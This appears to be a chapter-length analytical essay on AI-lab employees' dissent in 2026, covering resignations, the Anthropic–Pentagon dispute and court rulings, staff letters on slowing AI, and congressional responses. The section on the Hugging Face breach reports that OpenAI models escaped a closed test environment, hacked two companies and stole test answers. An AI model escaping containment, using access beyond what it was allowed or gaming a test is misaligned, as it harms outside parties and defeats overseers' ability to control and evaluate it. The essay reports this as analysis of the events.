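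A milder version of the charge could be made against *AI 2027*, since Vance finished reading it worried about China. But an honest forecast could hardly have left China out, and in the story the race leads to disaster.

### Did it enrich the authors?

When Aschenbrenner published the essays, he also launched a hedge fund with the same name, Situational Awareness. Lawfare pointed out in 2024 that he was raising millions of dollars for a fund based on the essays' thesis. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025 and grew to $45 billion, much of it in chip and data-centre companies.

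He had also borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital. When AI shares fell in July 2026, banks demanded more collateral, and he had to sell most of the fund's listed shares to the investment firm Citadel at a discount. About $10 billion was left. He told investors "We let you down this month" in a letter seen by Sen and Saini of Reuters. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reported that the fund was still up 88.5% for the year to September.

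The charge of profiting is true of him, since he gains whenever investors come to share his expectations, but that does not mean he wrote the essays to make money. He says he gave up close to $1 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement clause, and predicting a government takeover was an odd way to promote shares in AI companies. A fund that size also contributes to the race. Buying existing shares on an exchange supports the share price, which makes it cheaper for the company to raise money later, even though the purchase itself gives the company no new cash. The fund also took a large private stake in Anthropic.

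The others' finances suggest the opposite. Kokotajlo and Brundage went to work for nonprofits. The twelve asked a court to take seriously their objections to a restructuring that removed the limits on profits, though any of them who still held OpenAI units stood to gain from it.

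## Early 2026: Resignations, and staff take sides in the Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

Over three days in February 2026, two researchers publicly quit frontier labs, and a newspaper revealed that OpenAI had dismissed an executive who opposed one of its planned products. At the end of the month, the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI sided with Anthropic, their competitor.

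### Three departures

Mrinank Sharma led a safeguards research team at Anthropic and had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. In a resignation letter posted on X on 9 February, he warned that "the world is in peril" from AI, biological weapons and other connected crises. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people, including those at Anthropic, to let their values govern their actions. He did not name a decision he thought was wrong or ask for a policy change, so neither the company nor the government had a specific claim to answer.

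Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI, was much more specific. She resigned on the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT and explained why in *The New York Times* on 11 February. She wrote that people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate them in ways nobody yet knew how to prevent. OpenAI had promised that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig expected the first ones to respect that promise, but thought the company would later come under financial pressure to weaken it. She proposed that business customers subsidise free users, or that an independent body oversee how OpenAI used their conversations. Readers could verify that the advertisements existed, but not her main claim, which was a forecast. OpenAI kept the advertisements.

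OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who ran product policy, in January, as *The Wall Street Journal* reported on 10 February. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic text, partly because she doubted that OpenAI could keep it away from teenagers. OpenAI accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. The timing suggests that her opposition may have contributed to her dismissal, but outsiders have not seen the evidence behind the accusation.

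OpenAI postponed adult mode in March, though its outside advisers had also objected to it. Campaigners have since used Beiermeister's case to argue for the federal whistleblower bill, which Congress has not passed. No known policy change followed from Sharma's or Hitzig's resignation.

### Anthropic's two refusals

Anthropic's leaders wanted to work with the military, unlike the Google staff who protested against Project Maven. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

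That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses" of Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could select a target and launch a strike by itself.

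Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough to be trusted with lethal decisions. He also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with the technology. For example, an agency can legally buy records of people's movements and purchases, but it has never had enough analysts to study everyone in them. It could use a model to assemble a profile of each person without breaking the law.

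The Pentagon held that the government decides how to use what it buys, within the law. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that his concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, defended this view in court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that a supplier which reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about whether its product will work in an operation. Voters can also remove a president but not the head of an AI company. But the Pentagon's position assumes that existing law is adequate, which Anthropic disputed.

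Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, the Pentagon would either label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said no military contractor could do any business with the company. He used a power that Congress created in 2010 to keep adversaries from sabotaging sensitive military computer systems.

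The two sides kept negotiating. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, the Pentagon official Emil Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Michael announced the next day that there was no active negotiation. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

### What Google and OpenAI employees did

While Anthropic was holding out, the Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. In an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", employees of the two companies asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together", as Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported. They wanted both companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

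The signatories believed that the Pentagon was exploiting each company's worry that its rivals would agree first. They argued that this could work only if "none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026), and the letter was meant to provide that knowledge.

More than 200 people had signed by 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). A day later the list had 573 names from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the total at nearly a thousand. That was under 1% of Google's workforce, compared with about 5% for the Maven letter, although most Google employees do not work on AI models. In a separate letter, more than 100 of Google's AI staff asked its chief scientist,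 Jeff Dean, for the same two limits on Google's Gemini models, according to The Decoder.

Dean, who had defended Google's handling of Timnit Gebru's paper in 2020, had already voiced support for Anthropic's position. On 9 March he and more than 30 other employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards*). They signed in a personal capacity, not for their employers (Fortune, 2026). They told the court that punishing Anthropic would discourage experts from openly debating the risks of AI.

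Insiders had rarely sided with a lab's management, and here they supported a competitor's. Their own companies could win Anthropic's contracts if the Pentagon drove it out of defence work, so their support is harder to dismiss as self-interest. Some may have worried, though, that the government would treat their own employer the same way.

### What their employers did

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. According to Hvylya, citing a report in *The Atlantic*, Sam Altman was already negotiating with the Pentagon when he said earlier that week that OpenAI would also refuse to allow its models in autonomous weapons.

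Altman said that OpenAI had kept the same limits as Anthropic and had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every lab. But the contract language OpenAI published allowed use for "all lawful purposes". It barred the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control, and the Pentagon can change its own policy.

After heavy criticism, Altman announced an amendment on 2 March and admitted that the company had rushed. Under the new language, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, and the restriction covered personal data bought from commercial sources. The amendment addressed one of Anthropic's main worries, but the word "intentionally" still left room for collecting Americans' messages while monitoring foreigners. The employees' letter probably contributed to the change, but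 customers and commentators were complaining at the same time, so it is unclear how much the letter mattered.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned a few days after the amendment. She supported using AI for national security but thought surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation.

Google's leaders did not adopt the letter's demands either, and later that year they accepted the "any lawful purpose" standard in their own classified deal. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, resigned in October over the company's military contracts.

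### Why knowing where others stood was not enough

The letter's argument is right only under certain conditions, as a simplified example shows. Suppose two labs each have a $100 million Pentagon contract. If both insist on limits, the Pentagon gives way and both keep their contracts. If only one insists, it loses its contract to the other lab, and government punishment costs it another $50 million. If neither insists, both keep their contracts without limits.

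How an executive responds depends on how much she values keeping the limits at her own lab. The table shows each choice's total value to her, including the limits and the money.

| What the rival does | Executive who values the limits at $120 million | Executive who values the limits at $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Refusing is worth $220 million, accepting $200 million | Refusing is worth $150 million, accepting $200 million |
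| Accepts | Refusing is worth $70 million, accepting $100 million | Refusing is worth nothing, accepting $100 million |

The first executive will refuse if she is confident that her rival will too, so a letter that reassures her could change her decision. The second will accept no matter what her rival does. Learning that the other lab will refuse makes accepting more profitable for her, because she can win that lab's contract.

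The employees could also reveal only their own views, because they did not control what their executives would sign. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff changed the company's decision by threatening to leave together for Microsoft, but the 2026 letter contained no such threat. Had enough essential researchers promised to quit if their company signed, they could have given even an executive who cared little about the limits a reason to refuse.

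The coalition was also too small. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and the letter came from staff at only two of them, Google and OpenAI. Even if both had refused, the Pentagon could have turned to xAI or another company.

Claude was harder to replace than Google's work on Maven had been, at least in the short term. The military was using Claude extensively in the war with Iran, and some officials credited Anthropic with much of America's lead over China in military AI, according to Axios. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove the company's products. That dependence gave Anthropic some bargaining power, and may explain why Michael was still trying to reach an agreement in March. But solidarity between employees did not stop rivals from taking the refused work. It may have improved the wording of one rival's contract, which would be its clearest achievement.

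### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to bring two cases because Hegseth had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the Pentagon's other designation by two votes to one on 25 September.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
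|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the court thought the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the first designation were unlawful | The second designation was lawful |
| Next step | The government was expected to appeal | Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

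The judges disagreed partly because the laws differ. An American company more easily counts as "any person" than as an adversary. But the judges also read the evidence differently.

Lin found that Anthropic could not alter or switch off a model once the military was running it. She thought that officials who truly feared sabotage would not have kept negotiating with the company or discussed using its next model, Mythos. The D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) focused on what the company could build into a model beforehand. They noted that Claude's restrictions had already stopped it from doing some tasks for government users, and that there had been a dispute over its use in an overseas operation. Lin's order gives a milder account, in which the refusals came from a commercial version of Claude at a public health agency and Amodei had told the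 Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

The employees' brief had a small influence on Lin's ruling. She cited it as evidence that the government's actions would discourage people from speaking, but the government had not disputed that point, so she would almost certainly have ruled the same way without the brief. The employees also filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit, one of 15 supporting Anthropic, but the company lost there.

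Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but they don't let it punish companies for unrelated business with Anthropic. Both courts accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. Neither had to decide whether AI should monitor Americans or fire weapons. Congress could limit those uses for every supplier, so that no company would gain an advantage by giving in to the Pentagon first.

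On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considered a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

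Anthropic could sue because the First Amendment bars the government from punishing speech. It does not apply to private employers, so a Google engineer fired for signing the letter could not have brought the same claim.

### A union at Google DeepMind

Some of DeepMind's London staff are seeking union recognition for more lasting protection than a petition can give. On 12 November the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee, which handles disputes over union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot whose result Google would have to respect. John Chadfield of the CWU complained that managers had treated earlier talks as a "box-ticking exercise", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). A company spokesperson replied that Google DeepMind had listened to the union's supporters and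 opponents and acted in good faith.

The vote had not taken place by 1 December. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported that the union would represent about 1,200 people, while Bot Mutiny put the number at roughly 1,000. Much of the campaign grew out of anger over the Israeli military's use of Google's technology in Gaza. Organisers want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, especially on systems that could automate killing or enable indiscriminate surveillance. Google has also let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices after a new law gave unions access to workplaces (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

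British law makes it harder to dismiss people for union activity than for an ordinary protest, which matters at Google because it fired staff after the Project Nimbus sit-ins. But if the unions win recognition through the committee, the law will require Google to bargain over only pay, hours and holidays, so staff would have to persuade the company to discuss military work. Even if they won a right to refuse a project, Google could give the work to engineers in another country.

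## Summer 2026: A staff letter on slowing AI and Jacob Coxon's resignation

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking the American government to help prepare ways of slowing AI development. Six weeks later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that drew more than 100 million views. OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter, but Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Within days, senators from both parties called for action, but by early December Congress had passed none of the main bills.

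### The breach at Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had just released one of the two, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was using the other only for research. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills, and they stole the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the test.

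Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that the models had also hacked a second company, Modal Labs. Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. Anthropic made a similar disclosure that summer. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the two announcements came about a week apart.

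After July, anyone who feared losing control of AI could cite a real case with a named victim. Critics had complained that earlier warnings were about imagined future machines.

### What the signatories requested

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, lab employees published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. Models would then help build their successors, perhaps faster than people could understand or control the results. The signatories thought that society might need to "buy time" for security and oversight, but that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone.

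Their one request was for the American government to back an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

They did not describe the tools, which might take years to build. If the United States and China agreed, for example, that no lab would train a model above a certain size for six months, they would have to define which training runs counted, find a way to inspect each other's data centres and decide how to respond to cheating. American labs that agreed to hold back their products might also break antitrust law, a problem that OpenAI employee Geoff Penington raised when he signed.

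The signatories did not ask any lab to slow down immediately. They set no date or danger level at which slowing should begin, proposed no law and made no commitments for their employers. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to pause later, with a third party to support it, but did not want a pause now. Few people at the leading labs had signed the 2023 letter demanding an immediate six-month pause.

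By July 2026 the government was already deciding which models companies could release. Officials had made Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks and had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But holding back one company's model does not slow its rivals, at home or in China.

The letter launched with 1,134 signatures (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). It had 1,224 a day later (blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) and more than 1,300 by September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). The signers included Dario Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Neel Nanda and Joshua Achiam, who had disagreed about the Right to Warn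 letter in 2024, also signed.

### A letter that employers endorsed

OpenAI endorsed the letter, saying AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, and that he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow down. Anthropic also supported the letter and noted that its chief executive had signed it. In June, Anthropic had become the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

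An employee who signs a letter her chief executive supports is closer to helping her employer lobby than to dissenting from it. By contrast, any OpenAI employee who signed the 2024 statement for California's SB 1047 contradicted the company. According to a count by Andrew Trask, quoted by Mowshowitz, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by the first evening, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. These percentages are rough because Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn. Anthropic's share may be higher because signing was probably safest there, but the company also attracts people who worry about AI.

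Some signatories went further than their employers in the comments they added. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. His colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Those comments were mild dissent, and OpenAI's endorsement of the letter made them safer to publish.

Because executives signed it, the July letter avoided one weakness of the letter that Google and OpenAI staff had written during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Those employees could show only their own views, not what their leaders would do. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a smaller lab, wrote that he signed the July letter because it helped establish "common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Each lab could now see that senior people at its rivals wanted a way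 to slow down together, although none had promised to use it.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, thought the signatories were "softpedaling". Their letter began by stating that a much better future was "not guaranteed". Soares compared this to engineers announcing that a bridge could greatly improve people's commutes while disagreeing about whether its chance of collapse is small or very large. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft but thought it was about as strong as it could be without losing important signatories. The 2023 extinction statement had taken the opposite approach, naming the danger but making no specific request.

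The letter's effect on the labs is hard to detect. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training partly in response to it. The breach is a more likely cause, since Altman was already describing OpenAI's pause within a day or so of the letter's publication. OpenAI had endorsed the letter, but that endorsement was no reason to delay training, and on 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than anything it had released.

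### Coxon leaves Anthropic

Coxon, 27, had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and accused them of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake. Anthropic's staff understood the danger, he wrote, but raced anyway because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He added that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this belief was "not a marketing stunt". He urged other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions".

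The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, but had not called it fake. He also did not think private companies should make such decisions alone. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but expected it to happen because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Jan Leike, by contrast, had complained in 2024 that his team at OpenAI had already failed to get computing power it wanted.

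Coxon left Anthropic with no equity in the company, as Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* reported. He had worked there for only four months, and staff must stay for six before any equity vests. He told Axios he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, but he still had equity in OpenAI.

This makes it hard to argue that he was advertising Anthropic. The company was weeks from a stock listing that could value it at nearly $2 trillion, so he would probably have earned a lot by staying two more months. He also held OpenAI equity, which could rise in value if investors took his warning as proof that AI was extremely powerful, or if the warning hurt Anthropic's reputation more than OpenAI's. But he had accused OpenAI's staff of understanding the danger less well than Anthropic's, which seems unlikely if he wanted to raise the value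 of OpenAI's shares. Giving up money is good evidence that he believed what he wrote, but not that he was right.

### Evan Hubinger agrees

The next day Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend), wrote publicly that "Jacob is correct here" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to find one.

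Samuel Marks, who led another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried. He wrote that researchers could "nudge AIs towards better behavior" but had no reliable way to align them. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

Hubinger's post is better evidence about Anthropic than Coxon's. Coxon trained models and had just arrived, while Hubinger was responsible for the research he described as unfinished. Hubinger also had to keep working with the colleagues and managers who read his post. California's whistleblower law does not expressly protect a post on X, so he was relying mainly on his employer's tolerance.

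In Hirschman's terms, Coxon's exit prompted colleagues who stayed at Anthropic to use their voice. Their statements agreeing with him countered the usual suspicion that someone who resigns in public has a grudge.

Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgment, and The Next Web noted that many serious researchers put the risk far lower. But the number is not unusual. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5%, or 10% when the question specified that humans had lost control of AI. The admission that Anthropic had no plan is more useful to a policymaker than the percentage, because it describes the state of the company's work.

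### Why this warning spread

Other insiders had said much the same thing before. Leike's resignation post drew 6.1 million views in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma's drew about one million when he left Anthropic in February 2026, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Coxon's post passed 115 million within days. One person can view a post several times, so these counts overstate how many people each post reached, but the difference is still enormous.

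Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's timing was good because the public had turned against data centres. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, data centres were not yet a political issue. In February and March 2026, polls found for the first time that most people opposed them, and a survey shortly before Coxon's post found that 77% of people worried about rising electricity prices. People who already disliked AI companies because of their power bills may have been quicker to share a post accusing those companies of endangering everyone.

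This can explain why Coxon reached more people than Hinton or Leike, but not why he reached about a hundred times as many as Sharma, who left the same company as opinion was turning. The hacking incidents happened between the two resignations, which is one important difference. Coxon was also much clearer than Sharma, naming two companies and accusing them of risking everyone's life.

Coxon's posts had already reached a huge audience overnight, so Hubinger's support probably mattered less at first than it seems. It may have mattered more to politicians and journalists, who had to decide the next day whether to take a 27-year-old's warning seriously.

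Even together, these differences seem too small to explain a hundredfold gap. Lichtenberg also considers what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible the more they hear it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. A chance event early on, such as a few popular accounts sharing one post, can determine which of several similar warnings takes off. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was more right than Sharma. The incidents and the public mood probably made a cascade likely, and it may have been luck that Coxon's post started it.

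### Objections to Coxon, and replies

Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, which is a fair objection to anything he wrote about how the company makes decisions, though he had also worked at OpenAI and could compare the two. The objection is weaker against his claim about what people at Anthropic believe, which three of its safety researchers confirmed.

He also published no documents. Unlike Kelsey Piper, who had published OpenAI's exit contracts, he gave neither company anything specific to correct. But he was arguing that people should act on what the companies had already admitted. Lab leaders had signed the extinction statement in 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed the summer's hacking incidents themselves.

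President Trump suggested that the warnings were coordinated, calling the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" and writing that "brilliantly run Destructive Forces" would not stop AI. There was certainly some organised lobbying. OpenAI had helped write the July letter, and the day after Coxon resigned it emailed congressional offices urging them to pass safety legislation. But Coxon had just accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, so he is unlikely to have been working with its lobbyists.

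Trump also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. His adviser David Sacks later made nearly the opposite complaint, calling a plan by Amodei "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Strict rules could ruin some labs and protect others, but critics who make both charges need to explain which companies they expect to benefit.

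The hardest objection is that people who believe their work might kill everyone should stop doing it. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, argued that the danger came from one narrow kind of system: models that companies gave hacking tools, stripped of safeguards and let run for days without supervision. He thought the labs could stop improving such systems while losing almost no projected revenue, and that they carried on because of a quasi-religious hope that superintelligence would save the world. He also doubted these systems could ever become superintelligent.

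The companies would probably find this separation harder than Newport suggests. A lab removes safeguards in some tests to learn how dangerous a model could be, and the ability to work unsupervised for days is useful for programming and research as well as hacking. Rapid progress also counts against his doubts about superintelligence. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI was briefing reporters on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models. But Newport's practical conclusion doesn't depend on those doubts. He thought powerful tools and unpredictable models would cause serious harm even without superintelligence, and wanted Congress to consider acting.

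Marks gave the insiders' answer that companies keep building because they face commercial pressure and fear less responsible competitors. This reasoning can be consistent. Suppose a researcher thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if her careful lab stays in the race and 12% if it drops out. She reduces the danger by staying, even though she considers 10% appalling. However, she cannot measure the two-point difference, and she earns a great deal of money by believing in it. Her lab also adds to the pressure that its rivals use to justify their haste. Coxon said people at Anthropic sometimes seemed too afraid of OpenAI and China, and that this fear helped them justify pushing ahead.

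Coxon's decision to leave and Hubinger's decision to stay both follow from the view that no lab can safely stop alone. *Pacing the Frontier* makes the same argument, which leaves governments to decide whether to stop.

### What followed in Washington

Several of the bills that politicians promoted in September were older than Coxon's resignation. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed a federal testing programme a year earlier (Office of Sen. Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025). On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure and five days before the staff letter, Representative Lori Trahan and her colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from the largest developers (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). In a statement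 from Trahan's office, Representative Erin Houchin cited the breach as exactly the kind of incident that should not stay secret.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran also introduced their AI Kill Switch Act within days of the disclosure, according to *The Framework Podcast 07.28.2026* (Settra, 2026). The act would require powerful models to have a shutdown mechanism that a person can activate.

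Coxon and his colleagues did draw attention to these proposals. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) wrote that the warnings had "breathed new life" into existing bills and that several new bipartisan efforts had appeared within a week. The table lists the main events of September and how each connects to the insiders.

| Date | Event | Link to the letter or to Coxon |
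|---|---|---|
| By 10 September | Senator Ted Cruz calls the risk "scary as hell" | Lichtenberg presents this as a response to Coxon |
| 14 September | Trump calls the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" | His post answers industry leaders who want regulation, and mentions neither Coxon nor the letter |
| 14 September | Axios reports that two representatives are founding a caucus to work on federal AI rules | Solender connects it to the warnings only by timing |
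| By 15 September | Hawley and Blumenthal press for a vote on their 2025 bill | Their letter cites hacking by AI agents |
| September | Amodei calls for a slowdown, with support from Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk | Amodei had signed the July letter |
| September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduce a bill to ban superintelligence | Sanders was already working on legislation when Coxon's post spread |
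| 29 September | AI companies and Trump sign the White House Accord | No direct link, but Republican leaders had announced a meeting with AI executives during the uproar |

The hacking incidents are at least as likely as Coxon to have moved Congress. Hawley also wrote to Altman with 16 questions about OpenAI's part in the breach, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). Insiders gave politicians a reason to talk about AI that week, but a documented attack on an American company was a more practical basis for legislation than a resignation.

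Republican leaders disagreed about whether to regulate AI. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said of the most advanced models that "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson thought the companies could regulate themselves. "If they want to slow it down, they should," he said (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). But the signatories had argued that competition prevented any company from slowing down alone. Johnson also argued that a moratorium would give up America's lead over China, a concern that had led the signatories to ask for an international effort.

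Some House Democrats wanted Johnson to delay the autumn recess until lawmakers passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act before leaving for six weeks. By late September, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the midterms concerned electricity costs. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described it as relatively toothless.

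### Did Coxon prompt the Senate bill?

LaCasse, citing people who had spoken to Semafor, reported that Cruz, Thune and Senator Amy Klobuchar were working on a bill "motivated largely by" Coxon's resignation. If true, this would be one of the clearest cases of a single insider influencing Congress.

The original article, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), supports a weaker claim. It reported that Coxon had jolted lawmakers, but also that the bill was already in the works. On 30 July, 40 days before Coxon resigned, Klobuchar said that she and Thune would advance a bill on AI risks "immediately" after the August recess, according to *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* (Whitford, 2026). Aides told Roll Call that the bill built on similar legislation that the two senators had got through committee in the previous Congress.

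Coxon therefore cannot have caused Klobuchar and Thune to back the bill. He may have had more effect on Cruz. Klobuchar did not mention Cruz in Whitford's account of her July remarks, but by September he was helping to negotiate the bill. Cruz chaired the committee that would consider it, though, so he would probably have become involved anyway. The evidence supports, at most, the claim that Coxon made the senators hurry.

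The effect was brief. On 10 September people close to the talks thought the senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators were divided over how far it should go. Thune still thought the threats were real and that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails, he told Kight (2026) in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that their committee would not act before the election.

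Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)* later reported, relaying anonymous sources from the news site Punchbowl, that the senators had been close to proposing the bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Anthropic reportedly wanted labs to disclose their systems' risks publicly, and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to obtain injunctions (court orders to stop an activity).

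If this is right, a company that had endorsed a letter about slowing AI was resisting one way to make a lab stop. But the evidence is second-hand, and Anthropic's objection may have been narrower than it sounds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed letting the government block risky training and suggested that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. His plan was far more specific than the July letter, and he still opposed a general pause.

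### The White House Accord and the law in December

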